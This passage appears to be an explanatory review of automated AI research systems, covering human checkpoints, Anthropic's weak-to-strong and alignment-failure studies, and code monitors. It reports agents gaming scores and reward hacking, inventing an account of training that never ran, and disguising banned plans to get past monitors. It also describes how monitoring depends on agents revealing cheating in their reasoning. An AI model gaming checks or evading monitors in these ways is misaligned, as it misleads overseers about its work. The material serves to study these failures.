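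The study by Gao and colleagues shows that an agent can do a good deal of technical work under this arrangement. It does not show whether the arrangement saves time, because they did not record how much time the researchers spent or run the project without approvals for comparison.

### What a checkpoint can catch

Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the plan or the results. Agent Laboratory's mle-solver sometimes finished with 0% accuracy for every method it had tested, and the system carried on. A plan might also lack a comparison group, which is easy to fix before any code is written.

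Readers can find other errors only by comparing the report with the logs. One Agent Laboratory report, written with GPT-4o, included a normal-sounding description of 50 rounds of training that never happened.

The timing of human review also matters. Schmidgall's team saw the mle-solver run system commands on the host computer. They observed no harm, but a review at the end of the subtask comes too late to stop such a command. The physicists' rule of asking before any action that changes the state of the project could stop it, provided the software enforces the rule.

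In the astronomy project described in *AI Agents as a Research Team* (Gebran and Bentley, 2026), models did some of the checking. Two model roles detected that one evaluation had scaled its data differently from the training run. With matching scaling, the reported error fell from about 0.024 to 0.0037, and the researchers approved the corrected figure. The project also used part of the test data to choose between five network designs, which can make the winner look better than it is. The researchers approved this comparison with caveats about the data, which disclosed the weakness to readers but did not correct it.

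### Four faults and the evidence for them

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two workflows, Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist, for this kind of hidden fault. Both had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, a task invented so that neither could rely on remembered results. The team looked for four faults and found them to very different degrees.

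**Poor choice of benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the prompt included the best known score for each dataset, compared with 18% when the prompt left the scores out.

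**Data leakage.** The team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so accuracy well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. They found no evidence of this. But both systems sometimes used only a subset of the supplied data or made up their own, and their papers did not always mention it. The AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs.

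**Misuse of metrics.** Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist could report either or both of two equally valid measures, and the team arranged the data so that one would show better results. Neither system consistently chose that measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first, and the AI Scientist often substituted measures of its own.

The clearest fault was selecting results after the fact. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both used test data to decide which result to keep. The team gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

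These tests used 2025 systems, and a stronger base model might avoid some of the careless choices. The selection fault comes partly from the scaffold's design, which shows test scores to the step that picks a winner. A programmer can fix that by hiding the scores until the end.

### A reviewer with the logs and code

Luo and colleagues also measured how easily a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault, they prepared 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They had a Gemini model judge each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

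| Fault | Caught from paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms from paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The reviewer was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. A checkpoint that shows a person only the finished write-up may therefore be nearly useless for detecting these faults.

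The reviewer was a model, so people might do better or worse. Its instructions also named the fault to look for, which gave it an advantage over a real reviewer. The team had planted some of the faults by hand, including the data leakage, and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may leave less evidence.

False alarms remain a problem even with full records. Suppose 10 of 100 projects have a given fault. At the overall rates in the table, the reviewer would flag about 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 sound projects. Someone would then have to investigate about 35 projects to find the 8 faulty ones.

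### How much a good check is worth

A simple illustration, with invented error rates, shows how much the quality of a check matters. Suppose that a workflow has five stages, each of which goes right 90% of the time, and that one uncorrected error makes the final result unsound. If a person checks every stage, the share of sound results is

sound results = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each stage, c is the share of errors that the check catches and fixes, and n is the number of stages.

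| Check after each stage | Chance that a stage ends up right | Sound results after five stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Catches and fixes 20% of errors | 92% | 66% |
| Catches and fixes 80% of errors | 98% | 90% |

A good check raises the share of sound results by 31 percentage points, and a poor one by only 7, although both interrupt the work five times. The calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent and that corrections never introduce new errors. Real errors often cluster, since a misunderstanding in the plan can affect every later stage.

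In the same example, a single review at the end could do as well as the five separate ones. If it caught and fixed 80% of unsound results, 92% of all results would be sound. But fixing a bad plan at that point may mean repeating the whole project, and a reviewer who sees only the paper will likely catch far fewer than 80% of them. Early checks are worth the interruption for errors that take a lot of work to undo or that later steps hide.

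Checks also add less as better base models make each stage more reliable. If each stage is correct 98% of the time, 90% of results are sound without any checks, and a check that catches 80% of errors raises this to 98%. The errors that remain may be harder to find, and reviewers may share the blind spots that let them through.

### What the checking costs

Human time quickly becomes more expensive than the models. Agent Laboratory's $7.51 in model fees for a paper produced with o1-mini does not include the cost of the person's time in co-pilot mode. If that person spends ten minutes checking each of the seven subtasks and earns the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, their time costs $175, more than twenty times the fees.

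The cost is harder to bear when a system produces many results. Anthropic's agents of August 2026 produced 1,601 methods. If one person spent half an hour reviewing each method, the work would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, and cost about $120,000 at the same hourly rate. Half an hour at each of five stages would bring the total to about 4,000 hours and $600,000. Half an hour is also little time to read code and logs closely enough to find a leak between training and test data.

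A team could instead review only the 20 methods with the highest scores, which would take 10 hours and cost $1,500. This could catch methods that reached the top through reward hacking, but it would miss good methods that scored low because of a bug. It also requires a score worth ranking by, which many alignment questions do not have.

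## Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers, agents with no prescribed workflow

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nine AI agents worked on an alignment problem for five days, with no fixed steps and no human approvals. Anthropic calls the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) gives the technical account. A program could grade every attempt at the problem, and the agents scored far higher than two human researchers had. During development, the team also tried giving the agents a fixed workflow, but they did worse with it than without it.

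### Weak-to-strong supervision

People train today's chatbots partly by judging their answers. This stops working when a model's output is too complex for them to judge, such as a million lines of intricate code. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying that future problem with two current models. A small model plays the human supervisor, and a larger one plays the superhuman system:

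1. Researchers train the small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels for a task.
2. The teacher labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
3. Researchers train the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Burns and colleagues found that students usually beat their teachers. A student could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, but a large model may already represent the task well after pretraining, in which case even flawed labels can bring out that knowledge. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap between the two models. Encouraging confident predictions during training raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task Anthropic's agents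 later worked on.

Burns and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the analogy. Future superhuman models will probably be able to model human behaviour in detail, so they may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's errors. Current models were also pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, while a superhuman model may not have been trained on any superhuman work. A method that succeeds on two current models could therefore fail when humans supervise a superhuman one.

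### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues also introduced the score that Anthropic's agents tried to raise, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

All three terms are scores on the same test set. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the large model gets 80% after training on true labels, the gap is 20 percentage points.

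| Student's accuracy | PGR | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | −0.10 | The student is worse than its teacher |
| 60% | 0 | The student is no better than its teacher |
| 64.6% | 0.23 | Equal to the best human result in Anthropic's study |
| 79.4% | 0.97 | Equal to the agents' best result |

As the research group EleutherAI notes, a student that learned to imitate its teacher perfectly would score 0.

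A PGR is less reliable when the gap is small. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points, but 0.2 if it is 5 points, so a little luck on the test could look like a discovery. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap.

### Nine agents and a remote scorer

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Training either model took less than two hours. The main dataset contained pairs of chatbot replies, and the task was to predict which one people preferred. For two other datasets, the task was to judge whether a maths answer or a piece of code was correct. Each dataset had one set of test questions similar to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source.

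The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with functions for training and running models and code for several known methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and saved their code in a shared store. The team removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. Agents could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR as a score each time.

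Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, or giving some training examples more weight than others. It could then choose when to propose hypotheses, analyse data, train models or read the other agents' findings.

The team tried three ways of sharing findings: a keyword search, a remote search service, and a full copy of the findings in every sandbox. The full copy worked best, because agents came across useful results they would not have known to search for.

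### The agents' score and the human baseline

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat data. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours. Computing and model fees came to about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human researchers tuned published methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers for its August study, their time would have cost $16,800 before any computing, roughly the same as the agents' much better result.

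The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. Agents could test as many variants as they wanted on the same questions, so the top score partly reflects luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

Earlier human work on the problem had made little progress. EleutherAI used a Qwen1.5 teacher of the same size as Anthropic's, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student. It tried new training objectives, relabelled the data with the student's own predictions, and filtered out suspicious labels. Only one change showed signs of a consistent benefit, doing better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already bring out nearly all of the large model's knowledge. Anthropic's agents worked with a different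 student and different data, so their result does not refute this, but on the chat data ordinary training clearly left much more to bring out.

Some of the agents' methods are fairly simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all the examples at a lower learning rate. The human researchers had also tried training on confident labels, and none of their methods scored above 0.23. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, checks how well each of the teacher's labels fits the strong model's own representation of the data, for instance whether similar examples have the same label, and trains the student on the half of the examples whose labels fit best.

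Wen and colleagues found that the agents' methods became more complex early on, but their complexity then levelled off while PGR continued to rise. The agents often ran ablations and so learned which parts they could remove. Complexity matters because agents could raise a score by adding tricks until nobody can reproduce the method elsewhere.

### New datasets and a production model

Results on new data are better evidence than the top score. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to maths and code. They adjusted settings such as the learning rate but did not change the methods.

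The agents' best method carried over to both datasets. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset showing which replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data, well below the best.

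That method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, then corrects doubtful labels using the strong model's own preference between the two replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The team had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and thinks letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That is a little harsh, because the trial tested only one method, which was not the agents' best. But AI companies need methods that work on their own large models, and this study did not produce one.

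### Inflated scores

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers detected and disqualified the affected entries, and they used only the chat data for hill-climbing because it was the hardest to game. On maths and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions, so a separate test set did not expose them.

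Limiting submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the cap was extremely low, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and the same problems appeared. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did with maths and code.

Workflows can also inflate scores. Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist did this by using test scores to select results. In a workflow, though, a programmer can fix the step responsible, whereas an agent that designs its own experiments can inflate a score at any point, including in ways nobody has thought to block.

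### The fixed workflow that did worse

During development, the team tried a workflow in which the agent proposed ideas, generated plans, wrote code, ran smoke tests (quick checks that the code works), ran full training, analysed the results and started again. Wen and colleagues report that the agents did worse with this workflow than with none. In its summary, Anthropic says that too much structure hurt the agents' progress "badly".

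Their explanation is that an agent in the workflow could not adapt the process to the idea. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow still took the agent through planning and into full training. Without prescribed steps, agents designed small, quick experiments to test the assumption and moved to full training only if it held.

For example, an idea might depend on the strong model picking the same reply regardless of the order in which two replies appear. An agent can test this in a few minutes by showing the untrained model 200 pairs in both orders. If the model nearly always picks the reply shown first, the agent can drop the idea without training anything. A smoke test would miss this problem because the code runs without errors.

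A cheap test saves time on average when

chance that the assumption is false × time for the full run > time for the test

If a test takes ten minutes and a full run takes three hours, testing first saves time on average when the assumption has more than about a 6% chance of being false. Suppose seven ideas out of ten rest on false assumptions. The fixed workflow takes 30 hours to run all ten, while an agent that tests each assumption first takes 10 hours and 40 minutes. If only one idea in ten rests on a false assumption, the agent saves 80 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that freedom to run quick tests matters most when ideas are speculative and training is slow.

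A designer could fix this fault by adding a step to the workflow that tests the main assumption before training. The team's experience is therefore evidence against one sequence of steps, and a better sequence might have done as well as the agents with no prescribed workflow. But that sequence would be harder to write, because some ideas need no preliminary test and others need several. An agent can decide this for each idea as it goes.

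The evidence for the comparison is thin. It comes from the team's development logs, and Wen and colleagues say that the pattern was consistent across many development runs but that they did not validate these findings at full scale. They don't report a PGR for the workflow, the number of runs or the budget for either design, so readers cannot tell how much the workflow reduced performance or how much effort the team put into improving it before giving up on it.

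Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and three universities, had a similar experience with *Athanor*, a system in which agents train a small language model to be generally useful. Earlier versions had a form for each training recipe, an approval for each experiment and a central scheduler. In the team's experience, these constrained stronger agents more than they helped. In the current version, the software runs jobs and records results but leaves all research decisions to the agents. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used it to train a raw four-billion-parameter model for 104 hours. The trained model scored about the same as the developer's own instruction-tuned version, with 67.3 against 66.5 on one set of tests and 48.2 against 47.9 on tests the agents never saw. But the team reports no measured comparison with earlier versions of the system, so the gain from removing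 the structure is unknown here too.

### Vague directions and agents that converge

Wen and colleagues have better evidence on how agents should start, because they tested this at full scale. They gave each agent in one team of nine a different vague direction, and gave a second team of nine no directions. The team with directions improved much faster and finished higher. The team without directions reached a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

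The agents without directions tended to work on the same things. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each point in the run:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. For nine agents, H is 3.17 bits if they all work in different families, 1.45 bits if six do self-training and the other three each work in a separate family, and 0 if they all work in the same family. Without directions, the agents quickly concentrated on a few families such as self-training. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse", and the vague directions prevented it.

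Each condition had only one team, and agents within a team read each other's findings. One early discovery can therefore improve all nine agents' results, so chance could explain part of the difference.

During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, but the agents performed much worse with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only reduced this imbalance. Other ideas sounded well founded but did not work. Agents that had committed to them wasted computing time by continuing after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

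Wen and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents performed better with less imposed structure. Their experiment with starting directions is an exception, because a direction is also a form of structure, and it helped. This is probably because a vague direction leads agents to explore different approaches while leaving each one free to respond to its results, whereas a fixed workflow or a detailed idea commits an agent to work before it has seen any results.

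Zhou and colleagues saw the same convergence in four agents that received no research advice. Within the first hour, all of them were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples, which supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. The agents tried few alternatives later and dropped the ones that scored lower. Zhou and colleagues consider this narrow range of ideas the clearest limit on their agents, now that running experiments is easy, and attribute it to the agents being copies of one model with the same prior knowledge.

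Convergence may matter less when the literature already contains a good answer. In the later study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly their agents explored and how well they scored.

Agents that work separately can get stuck in a different way. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), independent runs of research agents with the same model and starting point stalled for long stretches at very different scores. Most solutions from any one run stayed close to a single approach, which the paper calls an "idea basin". An agent that starts in a poor direction could easily stay in such a basin. A shared forum can help it leave by showing that other approaches score better, but it may also draw every agent towards the approach that currently scores best.

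### Evolutionary search

A program can also keep ideas varied. In evolutionary search, it maintains a pool of earlier attempts, selects some by score, and has a model alter them to make new ones. It can favour neglected kinds of ideas, even those with low scores. Wen and colleagues again cite their development logs to argue against this fixed procedure for choosing the next idea.

Wen and colleagues object that the program uses only the score. For example, training might fail because the gradients, which determine how much each step changes the model, become enormous. The idea would then get a negative PGR, and the search might abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training log, see what went wrong, lower the learning rate and run the experiment again. They also expect agents to get better at this as models improve, while a selection rule written by hand stays the same.

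In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on problems in mathematics and computer systems. Their agent chooses which earlier attempts to revisit and runs its own experiments before submitting a candidate. They compared it with three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, on eleven tasks. All used Claude Opus 4.6 and could submit at most 100 candidates. The agent matched or beat all three on every task.

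Each result came from a single run, and some margins were small. An equal number of submissions also does not mean equal computing, since the agent could experiment privately between them. A separate test, in which systems sped up a program on a simulated processor, held spending equal. Using Claude Opus 5, the agent got the program down to 1,016 cycles for $25. The best evolutionary system, EvoX, was still at 1,098 cycles after $118.

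However, agents that run their own search do not always beat evolutionary systems. CORAL, another such system, also matched or beat the evolutionary systems on the eleven tasks, but on the processor task it reached only 1,148 cycles and lost to EvoX. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their system's advantage over CORAL to memory. Their system stores past attempts in a database and regularly replaces the agent with a fresh copy, which costs less than carrying a long history and makes it easier to abandon a stale idea. So the agent's success depends partly on its scaffold, even though the scaffold does not choose what to try next.

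*The Little Scientist* (2026) favors evolutionary systems. It put a model through a fixed cycle of hypothesis, prediction, code, test and reconciliation, and concluded that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". On that view, evolutionary systems were right to keep a population of candidates and let an outside program select among them. But the paper's agent had to follow prescribed steps, so it does not test the freedom that Wen and colleagues recommend. The paper also praises evolutionary systems for altering programs in a way that works even with small models, which are less likely than larger ones to diagnose a failed training run from its log.

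## Anthropic's August 2026 researchers, a fixed loop around a free agent

Four months after the April study, Anthropic ran automated alignment researchers again, this time inside a loop that fixed the order of the work. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to find training methods that would reduce each of ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in a small open model. The agents still chose what to try, but the loop determined when they had to write an idea down, what had to approve their code and how long they could train a model.

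### One round of the loop

Before the first round, four "librarian" agents search the web for earlier work and write a shared survey. One covers general safety training, another covers the particular failure, a third covers its causes and how to measure it, and the last covers recent related work. Each entry briefly explains how to reproduce a method, including its settings.

Five research agents then work on the failure in parallel. Every round has the same steps:

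1. The agent reads the survey, the scores so far and a briefing, which names the benchmarks and the rules but shows no test questions. It also does a new web search.
2. It ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
3. It writes a mini-paper giving the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings. The software freezes this text before anyone has seen a result.
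4. One monitor model checks the code against the rules, and another checks that the mini-paper describes the code accurately.
5. The code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate program tests the trained model and returns only summary scores.
7. The agent posts the result and the code to a forum that all five agents can read.

The next round starts in a fresh session. A memory file records what the agent has tried and how each method scored, so the agent doesn't have to keep an ever longer conversation in context. A run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop improving.

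People fixed these steps, along with the question, the benchmarks and the training budget. The agent decides almost everything about the method. It can build its own training data, fine-tune the model on examples, edit the model's internal activations or combine several techniques. It can also extend another agent's code or abandon a direction that has stopped working. The loop returns to the choice of idea every round, so a surprising result can change what the agent does next, whereas Sakana's AI Scientist only moves forward from idea to paper.

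### Models in place of human approvals

Chen and colleagues use models at step 4, where a human checkpoint would be natural. A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor reads the code and enforces three rules. The training data may not come from the agent or any other frontier model, the method may not use a larger model to generate data, and the method may not use benchmark data in any form. Without the first rule, an agent could write good answers for the small model to copy, and the score would reflect the agent's behaviour more than the quality of its method.

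The second monitor rejects a method if the code differs materially from the mini-paper, or if the mini-paper leaves out something needed to repeat the work. Approval covers only the exact code the monitors read, so the agent needs new approval after any edit. The scoring program rejects unapproved code.

These gates take no human time, which matters with 1,601 methods to check. They also target a fault that slipped through in Agent Laboratory, where one report described training that never happened. Freezing the mini-paper helps because an agent that already knows its result can, like a human researcher, easily invent a reason why it expected it. The frozen text lets readers see what the agent proposed, and why, before it had a score.

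Even an accurate mini-paper can describe a method that scored well by luck. Each team scored roughly 150 methods per failure, so the best score is probably somewhat too high even if every agent followed the rules.

The monitors also check whether a method complies with the rules and is described accurately, while a good human reviewer would ask whether the idea was worth testing or might have a side effect that no benchmark covers. The code monitor runs on the same model as the agents and may miss the same problems they do. Chen and colleagues do not report how often it wrongly approves or rejects a method.

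After each run, models also read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan to get it approved. None of the methods the team reported came from an attempt where cheating was detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

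Most of the human judgement went into the setup. People chose the failures, wrote the rules, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it.

### The score and the capability check

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the agents' score. For each, the scoring program calculated the share of the gap closed, as in the earlier sycophancy example: (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline). The baseline was the untrained model's score, and the optimum was 1. A method that made the model worse got a negative value.

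The program then combines the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, the result is

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

The ordinary average would be 0.5. If the third benchmark does not improve, the geometric mean is zero, while the ordinary average is still 0.43. An agent therefore cannot succeed by raising one easy benchmark and ignoring the rest.

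A method must also pass a capability check. The program tests the trained model on samples from MMLU (questions on 57 academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and IFEval (instruction-following tasks that a program can check). It rejects the method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three falls entirely below the untrained model's.

This is a lenient test. The samples contain only 200 or 300 questions, so a method fails only if a score drops by about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The reported method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In a revised version of their report, they added "largely" to the claim that the methods preserve general capability,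 and narrowed the title's claim from "alignment failures" to "well-characterized" ones.

### Results on ten failures

The agents found a method that passed the check for every failure, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
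| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in adversarial wording | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
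| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The target models had two to seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues chose a different model for some failures because they needed one that showed the failure and had plenty of room to improve. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the failures by difficulty in any one model.

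For each failure, the team also kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same kind of failure in a new setting. For prompt injection, for example, the hidden benchmark gave the model tools to use, unlike the benchmarks that counted towards the score. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The test was weaker for some failures, such as power seeking, where the hidden benchmark consisted of unseen games from the same collection the agents were optimising for.

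The team then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for each failure, and applied it to a larger model. The improvement on the hidden benchmark held up in every case. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so this is encouraging evidence that the methods work on somewhat larger models, but weaker evidence that they work on the models AI companies sell.

The team tested the trained models with Petri, which it had not used to choose the methods. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and rated the responses, so the ratings depend on what one model can detect.

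### How much hill-climbing was useful

Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer behaviour in the audits. Chen and colleagues took four methods from different parts of the ranking for deception and another four for prompt injection, then ran 100 audits of each. Petri's scale goes from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
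| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods gave almost all of the benefit. This might be because the benchmarks stop distinguishing between good methods, or because 30 minutes of training can only make a small model so safe. The benefit could also still be growing with better methods, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Across all ten runs, the teams reached about four fifths of their final benchmark score in the first quarter of the run, so stopping earlier might have saved a lot of computing with little loss.

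The choice of benchmarks mattered more than the last few rounds of search. One team of agents working on prompt injection optimised for a single benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The winning method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, although it transferred well to the benchmark with tools. Three other teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods produced almost no change on tests the teams had not optimised for.

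Some of the highest-scoring jailbreak defenses just made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The agents were good at improving scores on whatever measure people chose, so a poor measure could easily lead to a useless method.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. They could use AI assistants to find papers and help with writing, but the central idea had to be their own. The team then implemented each idea faithfully and trained the target model with three random seeds.

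The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. The margin was much smaller on deception, at 82% against 68%. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows 85% for the agents and 20% for humans on deception, but it compares the best method from each of several agent runs with the average human idea.

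The human researchers never saw a score, so they could not revise an idea that had failed. This is a serious disadvantage when failing to improve on one benchmark makes the whole score zero, because an agent that gets a zero can see which benchmark caused it and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

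The two best ideas for reducing deception show how much difference revision can make. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly, using its own answers as training examples. The human researcher's version concentrates on questions where the model gives in to pressure, and includes examples where the pressure favours the true answer so that the model doesn't learn to contradict people. The agents' version uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and the model must continue from the true statement and correct the false one. The researcher had found the main idea and foreseen the same danger, but had no chance to test refinements.

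On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the check, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. Five agents worked at once, so that is about 43 agent-hours, or $172 in model fees at the team's rate of $4 an hour, excluding GPU costs. One human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200 at $150 an hour. These figures suggest that agents can search through methods far more cheaply than people can. The comparison doesn't measure how well the same researchers would have done with a week and access to the scoring program.

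Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

### Runs that started from human ideas

The team also used the human ideas to start 30 new runs, one idea per run, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the guided runs, agents first had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve on it. They could bring in other techniques at any time, and could abandon the idea after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better.

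The two sets of runs reached similar scores. For jailbreaks, the team also tested whether it would help to give the five agents different ideas:

| Starting point for the five agents | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No human idea | 7 | Highest average score, but within the margin of error |
| One human idea, shared by all five | 7 | Similar |
| Five different human ideas | 7 | Similar, after a more varied start |

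The five different ideas made the early proposals more diverse, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 bits for a shared idea. This advantage was gone after about 20 methods. Later in the runs, all three kinds of team settled at around 0.4 bits, meaning nearly all their proposals belonged to one family of methods.

This seems to conflict with the April study, in which Wen and colleagues found that assigned directions helped. But the April directions were vague and sent each agent to a separate part of the problem. In August, each agent got a complete method, and in the main comparison all five agents in a team got the same one. Specific ideas made the April agents do worse, and the August instructions may have avoided this by letting agents drop an idea that wasn't working.

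The unguided agents were also better prepared in August because they had a survey of earlier methods. For many of the failures, the literature already contained a technique that worked fairly well, and a human idea adds little if the agents would have found something similar in their reading. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of runs had the same human research to read, so their experiment tests only whether a person needs to choose the starting point. The agents might still have done much worse without any human ideas.

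In April, by contrast, published methods had worked poorly, so there was more to gain from having agents explore different directions. So both findings can be true, though the August result comes from many more runs. Nobody has tested giving agents vague, separate directions inside the August loop.

Stricter guidance did change what the agents proposed. The team ran the loop again for sycophancy and power seeking with an extra gate, which approved a method only if a model judged it surprising enough. The best score rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking. In the Petri audits, the more surprising method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. There was only one run for each failure, so the results show only that a gate can push agents away from their usual methods without necessarily lowering their scores.

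### Fixing ten failures together

A method that reduces one failure could make another worse. The team therefore also ran the loop on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten kinds of bad behaviour together. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. The new score was

score = (k / 10) × geometric mean of the improvements

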